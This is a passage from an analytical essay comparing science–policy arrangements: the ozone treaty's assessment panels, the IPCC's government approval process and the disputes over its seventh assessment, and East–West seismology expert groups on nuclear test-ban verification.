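Under the rules of the 1990s, developing countries could increase their use of HCFCs until 2015, had to freeze it in 2016, and did not have to cut it until they stopped using the chemicals in 2040. In September 2007 the parties moved the freeze to 2013. They added cuts of 10 percent by 2015, 35 percent by 2020 and 67.5 percent by 2025, and brought the end date forward to 2030, with a small allowance until 2040 for servicing old equipment. They also deepened the cuts required of developed countries. The parties made these changes by adjustment, so the new schedule bound every party within months.

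The panels had been preparing the material for two years. In 2005 TEAP and the climate panel published a joint report on how the replacement of ozone-depleting chemicals affects the climate. The 2006 science assessment compared the benefit of ending HCFC production early with that of destroying old equipment and stocks. Guus Velders and colleagues, several of whom served on the panels, calculated in early 2007 that the ozone treaty had already done more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets was meant to do.

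By March 2007, nine governments had submitted proposals for a faster HCFC phase-out. TEAP did not publish its detailed analysis of an earlier phase-out until August, so the report could have influenced the negotiations but not the decision to start them. Governments also had other reasons to act. Factories in developing countries were earning carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, and the credits were valuable enough to reward companies for making more HCFC-22.

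Governments took much longer to act on HFCs. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing them under the Protocol in 2009 (The Indian Express, *The Kigali Amendment at 10*, 2026), but the parties did not agree until October 2016. The science had changed little in the meantime. Velders and colleagues published projections of rapid HFC growth in 2009, and the science panel's 2014 assessment found that HFC emissions could reach 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year in 2050, close to the peak for CFCs in the late 1980s.

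India and several Gulf states objected mainly that gases harmless to ozone belonged under the climate treaty and that the alternatives might not work in very hot places. More atmospheric science could not settle the legal objection, but TEAP examined the heat problem in a series of reports on alternatives that governments requested almost every year from 2012. The final deal let some of the hottest countries delay their limits on certain air conditioners and required TEAP to keep reviewing whether substitutes had become suitable. It also gave India, Pakistan, Iran and the Gulf states a later schedule than other developing countries. India, for example, must freeze its use of the gases in 2028 and cut it by 85 percent by 2047.

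TEAP's influence is clearest in the provision for hot countries, because the parties needed technical findings to write it and will need more to end it. Other causes better explain why agreement came in 2016. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, donors offered money, and large chemical companies had patented substitutes to sell. Each state could also stay out, since this was an amendment. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that 176 of the 198 parties have ratified it.

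### Emissions that nobody had reported

By 2010 every country had agreed to stop making CFC-11 for the uses the treaty controls. The gas still leaked from old foam and refrigerators, but its concentration in the air should have been falling a little faster each year. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or about a quarter.

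An extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year is hard to detect. Using the conversion factor from the 1985 calculations (23,200 tonnes for each part per trillion), it adds 0.56 parts per trillion a year to a concentration of about 230. Slow changes in winds can shift measurements by a similar amount, so the researchers looked for other evidence. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and the air reaching Hawaii carried CFC-11 together with other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia.

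A year later Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues located much of the source. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma record short spikes of pollution when the wind blows from the mainland. The researchers ran weather models backwards from each spike to trace where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because no station was near enough to detect emissions from most other industrial regions.

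The Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile found the probable use of the CFC-11, publishing interviews in July 2018 in which 18 Chinese companies admitted making insulating foam with it. That November the parties asked the science panel and TEAP to explain the emissions. TEAP's task force concluded that leaks from old products could not account for them and that somebody had probably resumed production, at between 40,000 and 70,000 tonnes a year. That estimate is several times the extra emissions because foam holds most of its gas for decades, so much of the new CFC-11 is still in buildings and will escape slowly.

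China inspected foam makers and prosecuted some of them, though it disputed the scale of the problem. In 2021 two studies in *Nature* reported that global CFC-11 emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes below their 2014 to 2018 average, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. The parties did not need a formal finding against China. Research groups discovered the problem, and journalists and campaigners publicised it. The panels' main contribution was to rule out the innocent explanations in a report that every party had requested.

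Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required its members to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable when it forms in their factories. China and India had already reported so much new destruction that global emissions should have dropped by nearly 90 percent between 2014 and 2017. But Kieran Stanley and colleagues found in 2020 that emissions had reached about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest on record.

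The decisions listed with the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/3* include one on HFC-23 for each year from 2022 to 2025, and the voluntary data-sharing agreed in Kigali was a fifth. The gap was among the more contentious items at the 2025 meeting, according to IISD, which publishes the Bulletin. The difference from CFC-11 is probably due in part to who is accused. China could treat illegal foam makers as criminals for its inspectors to catch, but HFC-23 comes from licensed plants, so a finding that emissions are too high calls a government's own reports into question.

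The parties do act harshly when a state's own data show a violation. North Korea's figures showed that it had exceeded its HCFC limits, and in 2025 the parties suspended its right to trade in those chemicals, the first time they had imposed that penalty.

### Warnings that led to no new rule

Some of the panels' clearest recent warnings are about uses that governments have exempted or cannot easily end. Halon 1301 puts out fires in aircraft engines and cargo holds, and airlines depend on recycled stock because new production has stopped. TEAP's fire committee told delegates in July 2026 that the stock would run out in 2035, give or take four years, while aircraft now in production will need it for at least another 50 years. Manufacturers will not commit to the leading alternative until they know whether regulators will ban it as a "forever chemical". According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin,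 the delegates discussed the issue, closed the item and left open whether to return to it in 2027.

There is a similar gap between advice and decisions on methyl bromide. The treaty exempts the gas when it is used to kill pests in traded goods, so governments do not have to justify those tonnes each year as they do for tonnes used on crops. The committee reported in 2026 that the amount in the air has stopped falling because of these uses, although effective alternatives exist for many of them. New Zealand and China have cut their use sharply over the past decade, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs considerably.

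Governments can also choose not to ask the panels for advice. In July 2026, Lesotho proposed that the panels review nitrous oxide, a gas from fertilised soil that destroys ozone but that the treaty does not control. It withdrew the proposal the same week, saying it might try again.

Governments readily accept advice that places little burden on anyone. Canada submitted steam plasma arc, a new method of destroying waste refrigerants, and TEAP's chemicals committee judged that the parties might wish to approve it. The parties approved it within months.

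### Who sits on the panels

An Ozone Secretariat note of July 2026 gives the membership of each body. The figures for the science panel cover the people at its review meeting.

| Body | Members | From developing countries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Assessment Panel | 66 | 6 | 9% |
| Environmental Effects Assessment Panel | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| TEAP | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| Refrigeration committee | 38 | 16 | 42% |
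| Medical and chemicals committee | 36 | 14 | 39% |
| Fire suppression committee | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Foams committee | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| Methyl bromide committee | 14 | 7 | 50% |

TEAP's terms of reference set a goal that about half the members of TEAP and its committees come from developing countries, and they come fairly close. The other two panels have no terms of reference of this kind. Money also matters, since the treaty's trust fund paid for only six experts from developing countries to attend the science review.

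Industry is closely involved in the technical work, as it was in 1989, and has hosted recent committee meetings for free. The refrigeration committee met in 2025 at the offices of Danfoss, a Danish maker of cooling components, and then at those of Midea, a Chinese maker of air conditioners. The foams committee met in 2024 at the association of European companies that make foam ingredients.

TEAP lets people from such companies serve and relies on disclosure to manage their conflicts of interest. Members must declare their jobs, shares, patents and paid advice every year and report any change within 30 days. They may withhold commercial secrets, but must then stay out of every discussion of that topic. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest. TEAP can bar one of its members from a subject by a three-quarters vote, and a committee's co-chairs can bar a member of their committee.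 The others may still question a barred member. If a dispute needs outside advice, the officers of the parties' meetings provide it.

These rules deal with individuals' interests better than with a shared outlook. In July 2026 TEAP told delegates that people wrongly treat all "forever chemicals" as equally dangerous. It called for regulators in different countries to align their rules, partly because broad bans could remove refrigerants and fire suppressants from the market. The European Union, which is considering such rules, questioned this, and TEAP answered that it is always "policy neutral". TEAP may be right about the chemicals, but the firms that make them would say the same thing, and individual disclosure forms would not show whether the firms' view had influenced the panel. When the United States asked how TEAP had decided which committees to keep, TEAP acknowledged a different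 possible bias, since it had consulted the committees themselves.

### Cost and the proposals for fewer meetings

From 2022 to 2025, the panels' meetings accounted for 4 to 6 percent of spending by the treaty's trust fund, whose 2026 budget is 5.9 million dollars (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Bringing co-chairs and other experts from developing countries to the parties' own meetings cost another 63,000 to 111,000 dollars a year. These sums exclude the largest expense, the working time of more than 150 volunteers on TEAP and its committees. The volunteers or their employers bear that cost.

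The trust fund is nevertheless running down. The Secretariat expects its cash to fall below the required reserve by 2031 if nothing changes, and in 2026 it set out three options:

- Keep the present pattern, with a working group and a Meeting of the Parties every year.
- Hold the working group online and lengthen the yearly meeting. The panels would still report every year, and the saving on their travel would be about 45,000 dollars.
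- Hold the Meeting of the Parties every two years. The full assessments would still appear every four years, but the panels might send progress reports only once in between.

The Secretariat cautioned that online meetings do not suit complex debate or sensitive discussions. In Kigali the parties chose smaller savings. They will try a four-day working group meeting in 2027 instead of a five-day one, and TEAP will present its progress report online. The foams and methyl bromide committees will report every two years unless the parties need something sooner, and some technical groups will meet in person less often.

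The parties could still move to meeting every two years. Most of the saving would come from the diplomats' meetings, since the panels cost so little, but the parties would also have fewer chances to send the panels requests. The Secretariat's plan puts the meetings in odd-numbered years. On that schedule, a decision on the CFC-11 finding of May 2018 would have come in late 2019, a year later than it did, unless the parties had called an extraordinary meeting.

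## Case history: the climate panel

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, nobody had established what caused the ozone hole. By 2013 the climate panel, the IPCC, judged it at least 95 percent likely that people had caused most of the warming since the 1950s. Yet no climate treaty has bound every country to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by a set amount. Firm science is therefore not enough to produce firm rules, since the climate treaties are still weaker than the ozone treaty.

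WMO and UNEP set up the IPCC in 1988, four years before there was a climate treaty. The General Assembly resolution behind it asked for internationally coordinated assessments of climate change, its effects and realistic responses (Keating 2026, *Q&A*). The IPCC answers to its own member governments, so the parties to the climate treaties can invite it to write a report but cannot order one. Governments had reasons to want this control. Pielke (2026), in *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States*, argues that the United States helped create the panel partly to counter activism that rested on exaggerated scientific claims.

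### How the panel writes a report

Each assessment has three main reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, which means cutting emissions. A shorter synthesis follows. The panel's rulebook, IPCC (2013), sets out these steps:

1. Scoping: a meeting of experts drafts an outline, and governments then agree on the outline, schedule and budget.
2. Choosing authors: governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the panel's elected officers select from those lists and from other published researchers. Each team should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.
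3. Drafting and review: authors assess published research and describe any serious disagreements. Experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and experts and governments get at least eight on the second. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors deal with the comments.
4. Approval: governments comment in writing on the summary for policymakers, then meet to agree it line by line.
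5. Acceptance: governments accept the full chapters as balanced, and the cover must state that they have not approved the contents in detail.

The panel's reports take a lot of unpaid work. The 2013 physical science report alone had 209 lead authors and more than 600 contributing authors, according to Hicks and Ward (2013).

Governments can influence a report before it is written. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reported a complaint by the panel's vice-chair, Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, that delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" in the working documents for the outlines.

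The approval meeting usually lasts a week. De Pryck attended the panel's sessions from 2014 to 2022 and describes in *Governmental Approval* how they handle a disputed sentence. The report's authors sit on a podium and answer objections. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet the authors in a corner of the room. If many do, two government delegates chair a formal side group that can run for days. When this fails, the minutes or a footnote can record the objections of a few states, but governments usually delete a sentence that many oppose. Governments cannot easily force a change on the authors, because a public revolt by scientists would damage the panel. In 2014, delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides found a compromise the next day.

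Approval of the summary can also affect the chapters, since authors must correct any inconsistency with the approved text. In 1995 the delegates in Madrid agreed on the sentence "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Ben Santer, lead author of the underlying chapter, then revised the chapter in line with the meeting, and critics in the American press accused him of doctoring the science. He had followed the procedure, but few readers knew it existed.

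### What governments did after each report

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that AI researchers should learn from the IPCC, and describes each of the IPCC's six assessments as closely tied to international climate policy. The timing supports this. The table compares the calculations in the assessments with what governments later agreed to.

| Report | What the authors calculated | What governments agreed next |
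|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would take an immediate emissions cut of more than 60 percent | 1992 climate convention: developed countries aim to return to 1990 emissions by 2000 |
| 1995 | Stabilising the gas at any level studied would eventually take emissions well below those of 1990 | 1997 Kyoto Protocol: developed countries cut by about 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008 to 2012 |
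| 2013–14 | From 2011, the world could emit about 1,000 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and probably stay below 2°C | 2015 Paris Agreement: a goal of well below 2°C, pursuing 1.5°C, with each country setting its own target |
| 2018 | Staying near 1.5°C would take a 45 percent cut in carbon dioxide from 2010 levels by 2030 | 2021 Glasgow conference: governments repeat the 45 percent figure, while their pledges imply a rise in greenhouse gas emissions |

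The timing of the first negotiations depended on the panel's 1990 report, but governments had already decided to hold them. In December 1989 the General Assembly asked governments to prepare for talks that would start soon after the panel reported. Warming had been front-page news since the American heat wave of 1988 and the climate scientist James Hansen's testimony to Congress that summer. The panel expected to need a decade or more to separate man-made warming from natural variation, and the United States refused binding targets in 1992.

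The 1995 report also came after the main decision. Governments had agreed in Berlin that April to negotiate binding targets for developed countries, eight months before the panel finished. Supporters of targets could still cite the report. In July 1996 the American delegation endorsed the report's findings and, for the first time, called for binding limits. But the 5 percent figure came from bargaining between the United States, Europe and Japan, and nothing in the report suggested it.

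The American Senate had meanwhile voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. In March 2001, two months after the panel had approved a firmer statement of human responsibility, President George W. Bush rejected the Protocol, objecting to its cost and its exemption for developing countries. His staff asked the US National Academy of Sciences whether the panel was right. The Academy broadly confirmed the panel's findings that June and the policy stayed the same, so doubts about the panel cannot explain the decision.

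The influence of the 2013 and 2014 reports on Paris is easier to trace. Their authors showed that warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. To have a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, the total had to stay under about 2,900 billion tonnes, and people had emitted about 1,900 billion by 2011. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year,

years left = (2,900 − 1,900) ÷ 40 = 25

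A fixed total of emissions means that net emissions must eventually reach zero, whatever the temperature goal. The Paris Agreement therefore calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, which no earlier climate treaty did. Governments would have been unlikely to propose this without the assessment.

The panel deserves less credit for the 1.5°C goal. Keating notes that commentators credit its reports with informing the temperature goals of the Paris conference, but small island states had campaigned for 1.5°C for years, and the panel had found few studies of how to reach it. The conference adopted the goal and then invited the panel to report on what it would involve.

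*Global Warming of 1.5 °C*, published in 2018, probably changed national policy more than any of the panel's other reports. It found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to limit warming to 1.5 °C. Britain's official climate advisers drew on the report when they recommended a 2050 target, which Parliament made law in June 2019. The European Union adopted the same date that year, and China announced a target of 2060 in 2020. The 2021 Glasgow climate conference included the panel's figures for 2030 and mid-century in its decision.

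The same decision recorded that countries' pledges would leave greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 13.7 percent above their 2010 level. In Paris, governments had likewise noted that their pledges would lead to 55 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2030, when a path to 2°C required 40 billion. Like the negotiators in Montreal, they knew how far they were falling short when they signed. The ozone treaty's parties then tightened their limits until they closed the gap, but climate pledges have closed only part of theirs. UNEP's projections of warming under existing policies have fallen from between 3 and 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement to about 2.8°C in 2026, and fully delivering the pledges would lower that to 2.6°C, according to bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026).

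### For and against government approval

Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC at the time, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the panel's findings because they had approved them. Supporters of government approval expect it to stop states from disputing the science later, during negotiations. De Pryck adds that most government comments make the summaries clearer, and that approval is one of the main reasons policymakers regard the panel as legitimate.

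The 2018 report was a hard test of this argument. The United States approved its summary that October but had the minutes record that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. At the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, that December, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, worried that others would use it to demand deeper emissions cuts. The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion". Approval had not stopped the four governments from distancing themselves from the report, but none of them used the dispute to claim that its numbers were wrong.

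Approved text may have more force in court than in negotiations, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in lawsuits. The best-known case, however, centred on a passage that delegates never approved line by line. A box in a chapter of the 2007 mitigation report listed emission cuts of 25 to 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2020 for developed countries as a group. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 percent by the end of 2020. The judges relied partly on how often governments had endorsed that range at climate conferences, which suggests that courts can hold governments to a finding they never approved line by line.

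The main objection is that governments delete findings that are awkward for them. The 2014 draft of the mitigation summary included a graph showing emissions by groups of richer and poorer countries, and a passage on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Delegates cut both, though they bore directly on the Paris negotiations then under way. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the text in his part of the summary. Some authors said the result was a summary by policymakers instead of for them. The full chapters kept the material, but few ministers read those.

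The learning models would predict these deletions. Figures that divide responsibility among countries affect how much each can demand of the others, so governments have more reason to fight over them than over the average temperature. Government approval therefore dilutes findings about who should do what more than it dilutes the physical science.

Scientists, as well as delegates, make assessments cautious. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, compared projections with later observations. They found that scientists, especially those writing the IPCC's physical science reports, had underestimated changes more often than they had exaggerated them. Sea level, for example, had risen faster than the panel's central projections. They attributed the underestimates to professional norms of restraint, which make scientists more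 afraid of raising a false alarm than of missing a real danger. Their examples included predictions of Arctic ozone loss, a subject on which experts controlled their own reports. Removing the delegates would therefore not remove the caution. A government that treats a panel's central estimate as the worst case will prepare for too little.

The panel's most embarrassing error, by contrast, was an overstatement. A chapter on Asia in the 2007 report on impacts rated the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as very high. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it stayed in. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, and the UN Secretary-General and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review how the panel worked.

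The Council published its findings that August. It judged the process successful overall but asked for a stronger role for review editors, a policy on conflicts of interest and clearer marking of sources that had not been peer reviewed. Governments revised the procedures at several meetings, and the decisions in IPCC (2011) cover the choice of participants, the transparency of reviews and the conduct of approval sessions. The panel also adopted a procedure for correcting errors. The glacier date had never appeared in the summary for policymakers, so the delegates who debated every line of that summary had no occasion to examine it.

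### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Under the Paris Agreement, governments take stock of their collective progress every five years and then submit new pledges. The first stocktake ended in 2023, and that year's climate conference called on countries to move away from fossil fuels. The second will end at the COP33 climate conference in November 2028. Governments have argued since January 2024 about whether the IPCC's next three reports should be ready by then.

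The scientists in charge proposed finishing all three by September 2028. One of them, Robert Vautard, told Reuters that governments normally approve such timetables within minutes (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026). In Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed to agree for the sixth time in a row. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained when the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting.

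| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Reports finished before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest option would deliver only the physical science report in time. The other two reports could still reach ministers before the conference, but technical experts would have little chance to work through them first.

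Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus wanted the second and third reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). China and Kenya also asked for more time. These countries have a real argument for delay, because the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, scientists in poorer countries have fewer resources to publish research in time for the panel to assess it, and small ministries must review thousands of pages. India's representative, Thiagarajan Jayaraman, complains that the models the panel relies on neglect rich countries' historical emissions.

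But the group of least developed countries, which has the fewest scientists and officials to spare, wants the reports sooner. Zambia suggested that the panel could finish in time and still include developing countries if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave those countries more support. So protecting the poorest countries is a weak explanation for the delay. Opponents of the later dates point out that major oil producers are among those asking for them. Russia's economy ministry replies that tying science to a negotiating calendar threatens the panel's independence. Whatever their motives, governments have argued over the dates for nearly three years, which suggests they expect the reports to have some effect.

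Governments also failed to settle the panel's budget at the meeting. In an online session in early December, they agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable until their March meeting in Singapore (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)). Skea had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Vautard said that work could continue, though "under very difficult conditions".

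Governments could not easily delay the ozone panels in this way, because Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol sets the panels' schedule. A government that fears the findings can only ignore them after they are published. No treaty gives the IPCC a deadline, and its members decide by consensus, so a few of them can hold up the schedule.

### The United States leaves

The United States, the panel's largest funder, has stopped taking part. In 2025 the Trump administration barred federal employees from working on the next report, and American delegates did not attend that year's session in China. On 7 January 2026 the president announced withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026).

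The order's effect on membership is less clear. Pielke points out that the order defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation and funding as far as the law permits. Under the IPCC's rules, its members are the countries that belong to WMO or the UN, and the United States remains in the UN. Reuters still counted 195 member states in October 2026. The United States seems to have stopped participating, but it may still formally be a member.

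American scientists can still write for the panel. The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, hosts an academic alliance that now handles their nominations (AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work*). But if American delegates do not return, the next summaries will appear without the approval of the world's second-largest emitter. A panel controlled by experts would lose money and perhaps some authors in that situation, but the IPCC would also lose some of the government backing that line-by-line approval is meant to provide.

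### Why ozone science led to stronger rules

Scientific confidence cannot explain the difference, since governments acted on ozone when they had less of it. Cost explains much more. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares official and academic estimates of what each treaty would mean for the United States. The table adds some physical and financial differences.

| | CFCs and the ozone treaty | Carbon dioxide and the climate treaties |
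|---|---|---|
| World emissions in 1985 | 0.8 million tonnes of the two main CFCs | About 20 billion tonnes from fossil fuels |
| Estimated cost to the United States | $21 billion (Montreal) | $325 billion (Kyoto) |
| Estimated benefit to the United States | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Money for developing countries | At most $965 million over three years | $300 billion a year promised by 2035 |

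The estimated benefits of the ozone treaty were about 170 times its cost, mostly because it would prevent deaths from skin cancer. The United States expected benefits of $1,363 billion, 65 times the cost, even if it acted alone. It therefore had no reason to free-ride and did not face a prisoners' dilemma. For Kyoto, the estimated cost was 27 times the benefit. These are single estimates, and the Kyoto figures were unfavourable partly because the protocol required only small cuts for a few years and Sunstein counted only the benefits to Americans. Later estimates of climate damage are much higher. Correcting for these points would probably still leave ozone as the far easier problem, because the difference is so large.

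The number of emitters is a smaller obstacle to limiting carbon dioxide than the losses each government would have to impose on a large part of its own economy. China, the United States, India and the European Union produce more than half of the world's carbon dioxide, so a few governments could make the main agreement. But fossil fuels support mines, power stations, car makers and national budgets, and few coal companies could expect to profit from solar panels. By contrast, a small group of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont and its competitors expected to sell the replacements.

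The availability of substitutes is the clearest difference between the ozone and climate cases. HFCs are a useful comparison because they warm the climate, as carbon dioxide does. In 2015 almost all governments accepted voluntary pledges on greenhouse gases in Paris, and ten months later they adopted a binding schedule for HFCs in Kigali. The climate science had not changed in between. Few companies made HFCs, and they were ready to sell alternatives. The ozone treaty also already had a fund and a technology panel. The comparison cannot separate the effect of cheap substitutes from that of the better institution, but it rules out weak science as the reason for weak rules on carbon dioxide.

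The IPCC also has no close equivalent of TEAP, because its mitigation authors are mostly academics who assess published studies and models. Parson proposed copying TEAP's approach for climate. But without binding limits to give companies a reason to help, a climate technology panel would probably have drawn the kind of defensive participants who spoiled some of the ozone reports. Subsidies and mass production made substitutes for fossil fuels cheaper instead. The cost of solar power fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and the early 2020s, mostly because of German and Chinese policies that no climate treaty required.

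## Case histories: expert groups that worked between rival states

Governments in the ozone and climate talks argued over money and blame, but few suspected one another of using scientific meetings to spy or to hide weapons programmes. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union suspected each other of this, and their scientists still had to agree on some facts. In seismology they eventually did, after a first attempt ended with each side accusing the other of bias.

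### The Geneva conference of 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from open-air nuclear tests had created wide support for a test ban. The United States wanted a working system for detecting violations before it signed, while the Soviet Union wanted to sign first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study how to detect tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a ban was a political matter but accepted in May.

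*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the two governments understood the meeting differently. The Soviet government thought the scientists would work out the details of a ban that was coming anyway, while the American government thought they would find out whether a ban was possible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat. The American delegation had three junior diplomats as observers, and the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said its scientists would need no political guidance. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes a single Western team from four countries facing separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

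The scientists agreed fairly easily about tests in the air and the oceans, which give off sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground test gives off only seismic waves, and they had measurements from only one such test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in 1957 called Rainier. They relied on the direction of the ground's first movement to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward, so the ground should rise first at every distant station, while an earthquake makes it drop first at some of them.

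The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts, which he thought could identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The Soviets estimated that 20 events would remain unidentified each year, and the Americans estimated 100. On 21 August both sides recommended a system based on Penney's figures. They had not agreed who would decide when to inspect a suspicious site, and they had not discussed how a government might deliberately hide a test.

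### How new data reopened the agreement

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, called Hardtack II. On 5 January 1959 the chief US negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the results made detection look much harder. The number of earthquakes resembling an explosion of a given size was perhaps ten to fifteen times higher than the experts had thought, so Penney's system would work only down to about 20 kilotons.

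The Americans had good scientific reasons to revise the estimate. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led their delegation, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier measurements. But the Soviet government had started negotiating on the basis of the 1958 report, and for months it refused to consider the new data, arguing that the seismographs did not match the ones the report specified.

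Seismologists from both sides finally met to discuss the data in November and December 1959. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs their argument from the verbatim records. Each side fitted a line relating an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude, and the table shows what the two lines imply.

| | American reading | Soviet reading |
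|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 3.65 + log *Y* | 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* |
| Magnitude of a 20-kiloton explosion | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Magnitude of a 5-kiloton explosion | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year larger than a 1-kiloton explosion | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The 1958 conference had put the last figure at 10,000. The two lines nearly meet at 20 kilotons and are furthest apart at one kiloton, where the scientists had the least data and a cheating government would have the most reason to test. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko had dropped readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, and also wanted to drop those from two Californian stations. The Americans kept every reading. Seismologists could defend either choice, but by then everyone in the room knew which government each one helped.

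The American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a test ban, yet every scientist sided with his own delegation on the technical questions. Hans Bethe supported a ban and Albert Latter opposed one, but both argued that a government could weaken a test's seismic signal by up to 300 times by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The Soviet chairman asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent it from ending. The meeting ended without a joint conclusion. Barth found no instruction telling the Americans to disagree with the Soviet scientists, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments, so sincere experts can evidently split along national lines when the data are thin.

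Later research supported the Soviet side's optimism. In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew that the number was about zero. Their later measurements in Nevada imply a magnitude of 3.9 for a one-kiloton explosion, halfway between the two delegations' figures. At the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the magnitude would be about 4.45, higher than either figure. This comparison is rough because the delegations also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use.

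The dispute led to more funding for the research that settled it. The US government increased its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold and set up about 125 standard stations around the world. As the estimates improved, American negotiators reduced the number of inspections they wanted on Soviet territory from 20 a year in early 1961 to between 8 and 10 by the end of 1962. Khrushchev offered two or three. The two sides did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests only in the air, under water and in space.

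The 1963 nuclear test ban covered the air and the oceans, where scientists had agreed in 1958, but not underground tests, which had divided them. Agreement among experts may have helped, but alarm about fallout also gave governments a reason to ban the tests that caused it. More than 1,500 underground explosions followed over the next thirty years.

### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

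Seismologists from East and West kept meeting in Geneva, usually to present separate national papers. After a meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete (Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*). Sweden proposed a continuing group instead. In July 1976 the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the main forum for such talks, created the Group of Scientific Experts and asked it to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system".

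Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, writes that governments restricted the group to seismology for political reasons. Its members were not there to negotiate a treaty, and they could describe what a network would detect without judging whether that was good enough. Richards and Zavales trace much of the earlier trouble to asking scientists whether detection was good enough, which is a political question.

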